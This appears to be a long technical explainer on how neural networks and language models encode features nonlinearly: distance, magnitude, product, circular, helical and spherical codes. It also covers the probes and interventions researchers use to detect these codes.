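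The linear probe failed only in a narrow part of the network. It could still read country just before the layer's last step, a ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Almost all of the linear signal was in 53 coordinates that were negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU erased it and left only the distance code, which was already there. The next layer turned the distance back into a linear signal, using units that each respond to activations beyond a line on one side of the centre. Probing the neighbouring layers would have shown that the network had the information.

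This arrangement looks deliberate, because there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would keep a clear copy of a feature in coordinates that the network is about to erase. One participant suspected that BlueDot had trained the network against a linear probe. BlueDot's page does not explain how it produced the code, but it says that most networks represent features linearly and that this one, built for the puzzle, does not. The network therefore shows that distance codes are possible and how to find them, but it is not evidence that they are common.

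The survey by Lee and colleagues classes eleven papers as supporting examples of linear representations and six as counterexamples. This ratio is weak evidence of how common nonlinear codes are in networks generally, because researchers choose which features to study and most of their tools test for linear codes.

### Reading a parse tree from squared distances

Distance can also encode a relation between two activations. A dependency parse forms a tree by linking each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", both nouns link to "chased" and each article links to its noun, so the two articles are four links apart. That number describes a pair of words, so no single direction in the activations of "The" and "the" could represent it.

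Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a matrix B so that the squared distance between two words' activations, after multiplication by B, matches the number of links between them:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = (h_i − h_j)ᵀ BᵀB (h_i − h_j)

This *structural probe* is a quadratic probe on the difference between two activations, with A = BᵀB, so A has no negative eigenvalues. A second version predicts a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its activation after multiplication by B, ‖Bh_i‖².

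The square may look like a technicality, but ordinary distances cannot reproduce a tree. Suppose three words all link to a fourth. Each lies at distance 1 from it and at distance 2 from the others, so every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the fourth word. Three points can't do that in any number of dimensions. Squared distances work because of Pythagoras. Give every link in the tree its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and place each word at the sum of the links on its path from the root. In the example, with "chased" at zero,

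dog = e₁, The = e₁ + e₂, cat = e₃, the = e₃ + e₄

The difference between the two articles is e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄, and its squared length is 4.

Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to two early language models, ELMo and BERT. The probe recovered syntax trees far more accurately from the models' contextual activations than from ELMo's initial word vectors, which don't depend on the rest of the sentence.

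White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether a more flexible notion of distance would do better. They used a *kernel*, a function κ(x, y) that equals the dot product of two vectors after some nonlinear transformation φ, without requiring anyone to compute φ. Squared distances in the transformed space follow directly:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

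The kernel takes Bx and By as inputs, so the new probe has no more weights to learn than the original. The best-performing kernel, the radial basis function, is κ(x, y) = exp(−‖B(x − y)‖²/2σ²), where σ is a fixed width. It improved on the original probe in all six languages tested, and White and colleagues took this as a sign that part of the syntactic information is encoded nonlinearly.

With this kernel, the new squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−d²/2σ²), where d² is the original probe's squared distance. It rises with d² and levels off, so for the same B both probes rank all pairs of words in the same order. Hewitt and Manning rebuild a tree by choosing the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance, and this choice depends only on that order. Any improvement in the trees must therefore come from training having found a different B, perhaps because the levelling-off makes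 distant pairs matter less. This improves the probe, but it is weak evidence for a curved code that the original probe could not read.

### Sequence positions stored as magnitudes

BlueDot built its network for a puzzle, but a magnitude code also emerged in networks that researchers had simply trained on a task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, which has to hold everything the network will repeat. Networks with 48 hidden units repeated 95% of sequences without error, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and those with 128 to 1,024 units repeated essentially all of them.

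At each step a GRU mixes its old state with new content:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication, u_t is the new content, and the gate z_t sets how much of it enters. In the network with 1,024 units, the gates of different coordinates shut sharply at different moments, so each token ended up in its own group of coordinates. In the network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the same coordinates as the one before, but with a smaller magnitude.

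A decimal version shows how such a state can hold a sequence. Give each digit its own coordinate and let the first, second and third positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence 4, 7, 4 becomes

h = 1·e₄ + 0.1·e₇ + 0.01·e₄

so coordinate 4 holds 1.01 and coordinate 7 holds 0.1. The largest coordinate gives the first digit, 4. Subtracting 1 from it leaves 0.01 and 0.1, so the next digit is 7, and subtracting that leaves the last 4. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. The network can peel because it receives each token it has just produced as its next input, and can then remove that token from the state.

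A linear probe for the second digit fails on this code. The digits play identical roles, so a logistic regression trained on all sequences treats every coordinate alike. It predicts the digit with the largest coordinate, which is the first digit in the sequence, so it is right about the second digit 10% of the time, by coincidence.

The researchers tested several probes on the state of the 64-unit networks after the last input token. A linear probe and an MLP probe, which both had to output the whole sequence at once, failed to decode it. A fresh GRU that did not receive its own previous output also failed, but one that did receive it succeeded. A probe designed to extract one scaled token at a time reached 98% accuracy. An investigator who made only the usual comparison between a linear probe and an MLP probe would have seen both fail and might have concluded that the sequence was absent.

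The paper's claim that a decoder without this feedback cannot read such a code is too strong. A decoder that takes its own outputs as input still computes a fixed function of the hidden state, and a feedforward network with enough layers could carry out the same nine rounds of peeling. The experiment shows only that the paper's MLP probe did not learn to do so.

Interventions gave more direct evidence about the code. For the two linear hypotheses, the researchers looked for a set of directions that held each token, or each pair of neighbouring tokens. They replaced that part of the state with its value from another sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the original sequence with the intended tokens swapped. For the magnitude hypothesis, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. They then replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and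 old tokens' vectors, multiplied by the position's scale. The table shows how often the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | One set of directions per position | One set per pair of neighbours | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

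The two smallest networks respond only to the magnitude edits. When the researchers stopped the scale from varying freely with position, success on the 64-unit networks fell to 21%, so the edits depend mostly on that scale. The search for linear directions succeeded on networks of similar size that did not receive their own outputs as input, so small size alone does not explain its failure here. As the last rows show, the magnitude edits also work in large networks that have a separate set of directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the learned scales, which can differ between coordinates, imitate the sharp closing of the gates. A successful edit therefore shows that the state responds as predicted, but a different code can respond in the same way.

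Small networks may settle on this code because they have few dimensions. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction for each of nine positions would require 270 directions in 48 or 64 dimensions, whereas the magnitude code needs only 30. But the networks without feedback used a linear code at the same size, so a lack of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The code also suits the task unusually well. It gives access to the tokens only in order, and numerical precision limits how many it can hold. Csordás and colleagues suggest that transformers might develop something similar, because they must fit very many features into comparatively few dimensions, but they did not test any transformers.

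### Products and binding

The magnitude code has to be read in order because each token obscures the next. In a product code, one signal can be read only if another is known. In the simplest case, a and b are each +1 or −1 and the activation holds only h = a × b. If b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, h alone gives no information about a, but multiplying h by b recovers it, since h × b = a × b² = a. A linear probe cannot do this multiplication even if the activation also contains b, which is why linear probes failed on black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

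Products can do useful work in a code, because they can attach a content to a place. A plain sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same for every order of the three digits. A *tensor product representation* solves this by multiplying each digit's vector f, the *filler*, by a vector r for its position, the *role*. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r, and the representation is the sum of these tables:

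H = f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third

Multiplying H by a vector u recovers the digit vector at a position if u has a dot product of 1 with that position's role and 0 with every other role. For example, if two positions have roles (1, 1) and (1, −1) and their digits have vectors f and g, the columns of H are f + g and f − g. Multiplying H by u = (½, ½) gives ½(f + g) + ½(f − g) = f, and multiplying it by u = (½, −½) gives g.

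Reading a fixed position, known as *unbinding*, is thus a weighted sum, even though multiplication produced the code. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) use this to explain why linear probes work so often. They argue that a linear probe for the subject of a sentence unbinds the subject role. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens and fitted tensor products to the hidden states. When they replaced the real states with the fitted ones, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. In three large language models, given sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", the fitted products accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activation at the full stop.

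These fits are weaker evidence for products than they appear. Zhang and McCoy multiply the tensor product by a learned matrix before comparing it with the activation. If the fillers and roles have enough dimensions, that matrix can give each combination of word and position its own arbitrary vector, and the model becomes an ordinary sum of these vectors. The fits do show that the activations are close to such a sum, which is enough for a linear probe to work.

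A linear probe fails on a tensor product when the position to read varies from input to input, as when another part of the activation specifies the position and the target is the token stored there. The probe would need a different u for each input, but its weights are fixed. Unbinding also requires that no role is a weighted sum of the others. The magnitude code does not meet this requirement, because it is in effect a tensor product whose roles are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which are multiples of one another.

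Tensor products are large. Binding two vectors of 1,000 entries gives a million products. *Holographic binding*, which Tony Plate developed in the 1990s as a way to design memories, condenses them into 1,000 numbers by *circular convolution*:

(f ⊛ r)_k = Σ_j f_j · r_{k−j}, with the index k − j wrapping round at the end of the list

Each entry of the result adds up one wrapped diagonal of the tensor product. Unbinding applies a similar operation with the role's entries in reverse order and returns an approximate copy of the filler, plus noise from the other pairs in memory. A cleanup step then picks the closest known filler. For a fixed role, unbinding is again a weighted sum, so a linear probe can recover the filler until too many pairs share the memory.

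Holographic binding is closely related to periodic codes. If f has a single 1 in place a and r has a single 1 in place b, their convolution has a single 1 in place a + b, wrapping round at the end. Holographic binding thus performs modular addition, and in Fourier terms it adds angles as the trained modular-addition network does. Linear probes can fail on both. Suppose the activation holds the convolution and the role, there are ten places, and all combinations are equally common. The activation then determines a exactly, but a logistic regression for a performs at chance because neither the convolution nor the role alone carries any information about a.

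Linear probes could read the whole board from Othello-GPT once researchers changed the target to "mine" and "yours". These probes use a separate direction for each state of each square, 192 in total, and do not capture how the directions relate to one another. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) fits a probe with one vector for each square, one for each colour, and a matrix that binds the two. The linear probes' weights can be recovered from these parts, and the geometry of the tensor product probe's weights matches the layout of the board. The paper suggests that the linear probes' directions may be projections of a more structured representation. That is plausible for Othello, where every square follows the same rules, but shared structure among the directions does not by itself show that the network computes with squares and colours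 as separate factors.

### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Squares are not always enough. On the ring of ten digits, telling odd from even takes a polynomial of degree five. A polynomial of degree m can change sign at most 2m times around a circle, so the best possible accuracy is 60% for a linear probe, 70% for a quadratic one, and ten points more for each further degree. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tested rings of 2N alternating points for every N from 2 to 8. Fitted polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, and those of degree N were right on at least 98.5% of held-out points. (They fall short of the best possible border for the same reason that the regression for odd and even digits had an R² of 0.)

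With so many possible nonlinear probes, it would help to have a principle for choosing among them. The paper derives one from a thought experiment. Suppose two networks give exactly the same output scores for every input, and both compute these scores by multiplying their final activation by a matrix. Suppose also that the activations extend in all d dimensions and that the output matrices ignore none of them. Then the activations of one network are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. If the output layer also adds constants, the transformation may include a shift, which makes it *affine*:

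h′ = Mh + c

The two networks give the same outputs, so the choice of coordinates seems arbitrary, and a claim about what a representation contains should not depend on it. For every probe f in a family and every affine change of coordinates, the family should therefore also contain a probe that gives the same scores in the new coordinates as f gives in the old ones.

The second requirement, which keeps the probe simple, is that the family be *finite-dimensional*, meaning that every member is a weighted sum of the same finite list of continuous functions. By the theorem, the only families with single-number scores that meet both requirements are those made up of all polynomials up to some degree, apart from the trivial family whose only score is zero. Degree 1 gives linear probes and degree 2 gives quadratic probes.

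The one-dimensional case shows why. If a family contains sin x, stretching the coordinate adds sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, and no finite list of functions can produce them all. The same is true of a function with a kink, because shifting the coordinate moves the kink to infinitely many places. But shifting x² by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1, which needs only x² and the lower powers x and 1, so a finite list is enough.

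An MLP probe also survives an affine change of coordinates, because the weights of its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes MLPs only because it also requires the probes to be the weighted sums of a fixed list of functions. MLPs of a given size fail this condition, since adding two MLPs of 256 units can require 512. If that condition isn't needed, the theorem gives no reason to prefer polynomials over MLPs.

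The symmetry argument is also exact only at the final layer. Earlier activations pass through nonlinear steps before the output, and two networks with identical outputs may differ there in more complicated ways. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that other layers may need other families of probes. The restriction matters in practice because the pressure towards linear codes is strongest at the final layer, and quadratic probes are least needed there.

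Even so, the principle rules out saving weights by keeping only the few squares and products that matter most. In the paper, the researchers tested such a probe, limited to 50 terms, on simulated data with 64 coordinates. When they changed the coordinates but kept the terms chosen in the original ones, R² fell to −18.3, far worse than always guessing the mean. A full quadratic probe, converted to the new coordinates by formula, gave the same scores in both to about eleven decimal places.

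A *low-rank* quadratic probe saves weights without this problem. With rank 1 it has a single product of two weighted sums, plus a linear part:

s(x) = (v₁·x + b₁)(v₂·x + b₂) + w·x + b

This probe can read a product code, or a magnitude code if v₁ and v₂ point in the same direction. Such probes do not form a finite-dimensional family in the theorem's sense, because the sum of two products is not generally a single product. The paper also shows that a change of coordinates never raises the rank.

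The main test of the low-rank probe concerned subject-verb agreement. The researchers first trained 30 linear probes on single words in three small Pythia language models. They then trained another probe on the 30 scores for a subject and the 30 for a verb to predict whether the two words agreed.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank 1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
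| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The scores are AUC values. The full quadratic probe has 1,891 weights here, and the rank-1 probe has fewer than 200. The full probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored lower than the rank-1 probe because it overfitted. The linear probe scores well above 0.5, probably because singular and plural are not equally common, so the grammatical number of one word partly predicts the answer.

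The gain does not show that the models store agreement as a product. Agreement is a product by definition, since two words agree when both are singular or both are plural. The researchers also took the subject and verb in each pair from different sentences, to keep the probe from recognising the sentence, so no model had processed the two words together and could have encoded their agreement. The models encoded the grammatical number of each word, which linear probes could read, and the second probe multiplied the two values.

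Combining simple probes is still useful in practice. Linear and product-based probes trained directly on the two words' raw activations scored 20 to 32 points lower on agreement than the rank-1 probe did on the 60 scores. The same approach helped detect chatbot responses that mismatch their prompts, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Given one score for the prompt's risk and one for refusal, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.906 and the rank-1 probe reached 0.976.

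## Finding curved codes whose shape is not known in advance

A circular probe can find only circles, even if an investigator tries 150 periods. An investigator who cannot assume a shape can plot the activations and look for one. Researchers use the term *feature manifold* for the curve or surface that activations trace as a property varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that they use "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope, since it remains unknown whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

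### From averages to a shape

When the values of the property are known, the search has three steps.

1. Collect many activations for each value and average them to get one point per value.
2. Find the *principal components* of these points. These are perpendicular directions, the first of which captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Plot the points along the first few.
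3. Compare the straight-line distance between two points with the distance along the curve. To estimate the latter, link each point to its nearest neighbours and add up the links on the shortest route.

If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, January and July are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.1 apart along the links between neighboring months, so the code is curved. January and December are 0.52 apart by either measure, so the code also closes into a loop. If the months lay on a straight line instead, the two measures would agree for every pair, and December would be eleven links from January.

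*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to measure along the curve. It assumes that each value has its own place on the manifold and that, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls as the distance between them grows. The shortest paths on the manifold then have the same lengths as the shortest paths between the values, up to a choice of unit. Over longer ranges, cosine similarity need not follow the distance between values. However, estimates of path length depend on which neighbouring points are linked, and linking too many may create a shortcut across a fold.

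### Shapes that a projection can create

A smooth curve in a plot of principal components is only limited evidence of a curved code, because a random walk produces one too. Suppose the average activations for the numbers 1 to 150 follow a random walk, in which each differs from the last by a step in a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The position of number n along the k-th component then follows a wave, roughly cos(πkn/150). The first two components show a U-shaped arc, the first three show a twisting curve, and the first six hold about 91% of the variance. A plot like this mainly shows that neighbouring values have similar activations.

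Shuffling the labels before averaging gives a first control. If an equally clear shape appears after the shuffle, it comes from noise or from the method. The random walk still passes this test, because its averages differ from one value to the next.

Held-out values give a stricter control. The investigator fits the projection and the shape to some of the values and predicts where the others will fall. Leaving out single values is an easy test, since any smooth curve passes close to a missing point between two known ones. Leaving out a whole stretch is harder, and so is predicting that the curve will close, which a random walk in many dimensions almost never does. (A statistical comparison of candidate shapes can go further.)

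### Searching without labels

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A *feature* is one of these directions together with the rule for when and how strongly to use it. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used these features to search for curved codes. When a code is circular, the autoencoder tends to learn many directions spread round the circle and to use only those near the current point. Two directions could describe the circle, since it lies in a plane, but the autoencoder would then have to use both for nearly every point, and its training penalises each extra direction it uses. Neighbouring directions round the circle are similar, so they form a chain that a clustering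 method can find.

The researchers first tested this idea on artificial activations drawn from two circles in separate planes. The clusters matched the two planes, and the features in each cluster rebuilt its circle almost exactly.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish an autoencoder that covers a whole manifold with one small group of features, all active together, from one that tiles it with features that each respond to a small region. In practice they found a mixture of the two, with redundant features and uneven coverage, so no single feature reveals the manifold's shape. They conclude that similarity between feature directions is not always enough to identify which features belong to a group.

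Their alternative is to look at which features are active at the same time. The Ising model, a statistical model from physics, gives each pair of features a coupling, which is positive if they tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that tile a curve often exclude each other, which makes them recognisable as a group. On simulated data, the couplings separated the features of different manifolds, and the features in each group reconstructed the right shape.

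### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 features from one layer of GPT-2-small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt activations from its features alone and plotted the result along pairs of principal components. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found three with circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. In Mistral 7B they inspected roughly 2,000 clusters and found the days and months again, with the word "winter" between December and January.

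Seven points can be arranged around a ring in 360 different orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, and twelve points in about 20 million. A long enough search could therefore find a ring of weekdays in the correct order by luck, but not a ring of months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the features were active. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the whole structure is closer to a cone.

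They also wanted to know whether a two-dimensional feature was really a single feature or just two one-dimensional ones side by side. By their definition, a feature f is *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. An example is a code that gives each breed of dog its own direction.

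Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measured how close each cluster came:

S(f) = the smallest I(a; b) over all rotations

M(f) = the largest share of points for which |v·f + c| < 0.1 × √(mean of (v·f + c)²), over all v and c

I(a; b) is the mutual information, or how much one part reveals about the other. M is the largest share of points that any narrow band contains. A feature that cannot be split should have a high S and a low M.

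The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by S × (1 − M). This ranking narrows the search, but combining the two scores differently moved the months down to 105th. It also does not show whether the points form a circle. Seven tight groups of points scattered at random over a plane would have a high S too, because one coordinate would identify the day and hence the other coordinate.

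The interventions used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers trained a circular probe on the five leading components of the activations at the word for the day or month. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.

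In the early layers, changing only the circular part of the activation affected the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. For points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. These results show that later layers can get the day in the question from the circle alone.

The plane found by clustering also worked, although the autoencoder had learned it without calendar labels. The researchers subtracted the intended answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative number means the edit succeeded. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the ordinary probe. When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the ordinary probe failed, with an average of 0.03, while the plane from clustering still averaged −2.32.

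None of this establishes that the model calculates by moving round the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead, and an intervention supports this. When they transferred the part of the activation that held the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114) rather than "February".

Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few clear shapes. Other curved features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may have missed them, or they may be rare.

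### Counting characters on a curve

To predict line breaks in text wrapped to a maximum width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens of varying length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the breaks reliably by the third line.

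The researchers averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components held 95% of the variance of these averages. A linear probe for the count still reached an R² of 0.985, with a typical error of four or five characters, so an investigator who used only the probe might well have reported a straight line.

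The 95% is weak evidence by itself, since the random walk reaches 91%. The interventions are much stronger evidence. Removing the leading components from an early layer harmed the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. In one prompt, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, only within the six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

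The dictionary features each describe part of the same curve. Ten of them respond to overlapping ranges of character counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Together, these ten features rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks.

**Why the curve helps.** A straight line has room for 150 counts only if the activations become very long or neighbouring counts lie close together. Longer activations bring little benefit, because transformers repeatedly rescale them to a standard length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them all, but it would take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Consider

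c(n) = (cos πn/150, sin πn/150, cos πn/10, sin πn/10) / √2

The first two coordinates make half a turn over the whole range and give the rough count. The other two make a full turn every 20 characters and distinguish neighbouring counts. Every point is at distance 1 from the origin, and neighbouring counts are 0.22 apart, about 16 times the 0.013 they would be on a straight line from −1 to 1.

A linear regression for n on this code has an R² of 0.986, even without noise. The closeness to Claude's 0.985 is a coincidence, since real activations are noisy. The regression relies almost entirely on the half turn and is typically off by five characters, whereas a linear probe with 150 classes would identify every count correctly. In Claude, the 150-class probe was also off by about five characters, which the researchers attribute to noise. Comparing the two probes would therefore not have revealed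 the curve either.

Packing many counts into few dimensions gives some distant counts similar representations. In probes of Claude, this appears as faint extra bands of response on either side of the correct count, which the researchers call *ringing*. They reproduced it by projecting a ring of 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, onto five dimensions.

**How attention compares two curves.** The model stores the width of the previous line on a second curve, at the line-break token. An attention head compares the two by multiplying the current token's activation by one matrix and the earlier token's by another, then taking the dot product. On a simple pair of circles, the matrices can rotate one by a fixed offset e, and the score for count i and width k becomes

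cos(w(i + e − k))

where w sets how fast the points turn. The score peaks when exactly e characters remain, whatever the width. If both quantities lay on a line through zero, the score would be a multiple of i × k, which has no such peak.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. Before the matrices were applied, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it was close to 1 for pairs in which the count was slightly below the width. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together covered the range.

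Later, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

The researchers say they first tried probing and interventions without the dictionary features and made little progress. In hindsight, their probes had the wrong targets, such as a blend of position and line width.

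### A helix in an open model

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, so a check in an open model is useful. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) repeated the analysis in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.86 at its best layer. Three components explained 96.8% of the variance of the averages, compared with about 83% for a random walk, and the averages formed a rough helix. Removing these components sharply increased line-break errors, while removing three random dimensions had little effect.

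They compared the activations with an ideal helix,

(cos 2πn/155, sin 2πn/155, n/155)

up to rotation, scale and position. It accounted for 69% of the variance between counts of 20 and 150. This share refers to a three-dimensional projection, chosen by probes for the count and for its sine and cosine, and not to the whole activation. Over that range the helix completes only 84% of a turn, so the fit does not show that the code repeats, and another gently twisting curve might fit as well.

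The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to bring the activations closer to the helix, without training on the correct line breaks. The fit rose from 0.69 to 0.93, and the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the text reduced the error further, to 4.6, but raised the fit only to 0.73. When they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error barely changed, at 12.9. The helix is clearly related to the task, but a closer fit is neither necessary for good performance nor enough to produce it.

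### A sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report a representation that forms a closed surface. They put 188 names, including 85 bright stars and all 88 constellations, into 25 phrases such as "in star atlases X lies close to" and gave these to seven open models. They took the activation at the last token, kept its leading principal components and trained a linear regression to predict each object's three coordinates on a unit sphere. They left each object out of the regression used to test it.

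In six of the seven models, the best layers gave an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. In many models, eight components were enough. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, was the exception, but it could still place more than 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked for their coordinates. A model can therefore give accurate positions even when this sphere is not found in its layers.

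Several controls address other explanations:

- **Other phrases.** With prompts about an object's age or discovery, the signal in the first eight components almost vanished. The sphere depends on a question about nearness.
- **A flat map.** Astronomers give positions as declination, which works like latitude, and right ascension, which works like longitude and jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. The researchers tested how much each coordinate contributed to the distances between activations. Right ascension contributed nothing beyond what the sphere explained.
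- **A map in three dimensions.** An object's distance from the centre of the fitted sphere showed no consistent relation to its distance from the Earth. It did depend on the type of object, with constellations further out than stars.

Leaving out one object at a time is a fairly easy test here. When the regression leaves out the star Betelgeuse, it is still fitted to Rigel and to Orion, the constellation that contains both stars. The typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, close to the best median errors, so information about each star's constellation could account for much of the precision. It could not account for all of it, because eight components are too few to represent 88 unrelated constellations, so the constellations must themselves be arranged roughly as they are in the sky. Holding out whole regions of the sky would be a better test, as holding out countries was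 for maps of the Earth.

The sphere could also be a result of the prompts. The model has to continue each phrase with the name of a neighbour, and objects close together in the sky share likely continuations. Activations that reflect those continuations could form a sphere even if the model never uses a map. The researchers raise a similar possibility, that the shape comes from which names occur together in text. They performed no interventions, so it remains unknown whether the model uses the sphere.

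They say this is the first curved feature manifold they know of that has more than one dimension and does not split into simpler ones. That claim may be too strong, since Bhalla and colleagues had already described colours on a bowl-shaped surface in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What a linear probe recovers from these shapes

The table gives the best possible linear result for ideal, noise-free versions of the three shapes. The character counts lie on the four-dimensional curve c(n).

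| Code | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays on a circle | Sine and cosine of the day | 1 |
| Weekdays on a circle | Day as a number from 1 to 7 | 0.66 |
| Character counts on a curve | Count | 0.986 |
| Stars spread evenly over a sphere | Three coordinates in space | 1 |
| Stars spread evenly over a sphere | Declination | 0.99 |
| Stars spread evenly over a sphere | Right ascension | 0.56 |

A linear probe can perfectly recover the coordinates of the space containing each shape, but only if the investigator supplies those coordinates as the target. The probe scores low on targets whose values jump at a point on the shape, between Sunday and Monday or at 360 degrees. Declination and the character count have no such jump, so the probe scores almost as well on them as it would if they were encoded along a straight line, and the score does not reveal the curve.

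Even a perfect score for the three coordinates does not show that the activations lie on a sphere, because the target is spherical regardless of how the activations vary in other directions. Reversing the regression, as Kutluozen and colleagues did, would test whether the activations lie on a sphere.

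## Reading information spread across positions in a sequence or image

Some properties are encoded in how activations change across a text, so a probe that reads one token at a time can miss them. Suppose one coordinate is +1 or −1 at every token. In some texts it keeps the same sign throughout, and in others it alternates. If both kinds of text start with either sign equally often, the coordinate is equally likely to be +1 or −1 at any given token in either kind. No probe that reads only that token can tell them apart, however flexible it is. Attention may or may not copy this information into individual tokens.

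One remedy is to treat each coordinate as a signal along the text and separate its low frequencies (slow changes) from its high frequencies (fast changes). These frequencies describe how the coordinate varies across token positions, not across the values of a property.

### Filtering activations along a text

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, applied the *discrete cosine transform* (DCT), a standard tool in audio and image compression, to a language model's activations. The procedure has five steps.

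1. Take one coordinate and list its values x₀, x₁, …, x_{N−1} at the N tokens of a text.
2. For each k from 0 to N − 1, compute how strongly the list resembles a cosine wave: f_k = Σₙ xₙ · cos(π(n + ½)k/N).
3. Keep the f_k in a chosen band of frequencies and set the others to zero.
4. Invert the transform, which gives a filtered value at every token.
5. Repeat for every coordinate, and train a linear probe on the filtered activation of each token.

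Wave k repeats every 2N/k tokens. For k = 0 it is constant, so f₀ measures the average over the text.

In the following example of eight tokens, one coordinate holds the sum of two signals. The first changes sign once, as a signal for the topic might, and the second changes sign at every token.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
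| Alternating signal | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Activation (their sum) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Low band, k = 0 to 3 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −1.00 | −1.31 | −1.38 |
| High band, k = 4 to 7 | 0.62 | −1.31 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 0.38 | −1.00 | 1.31 | −0.62 |

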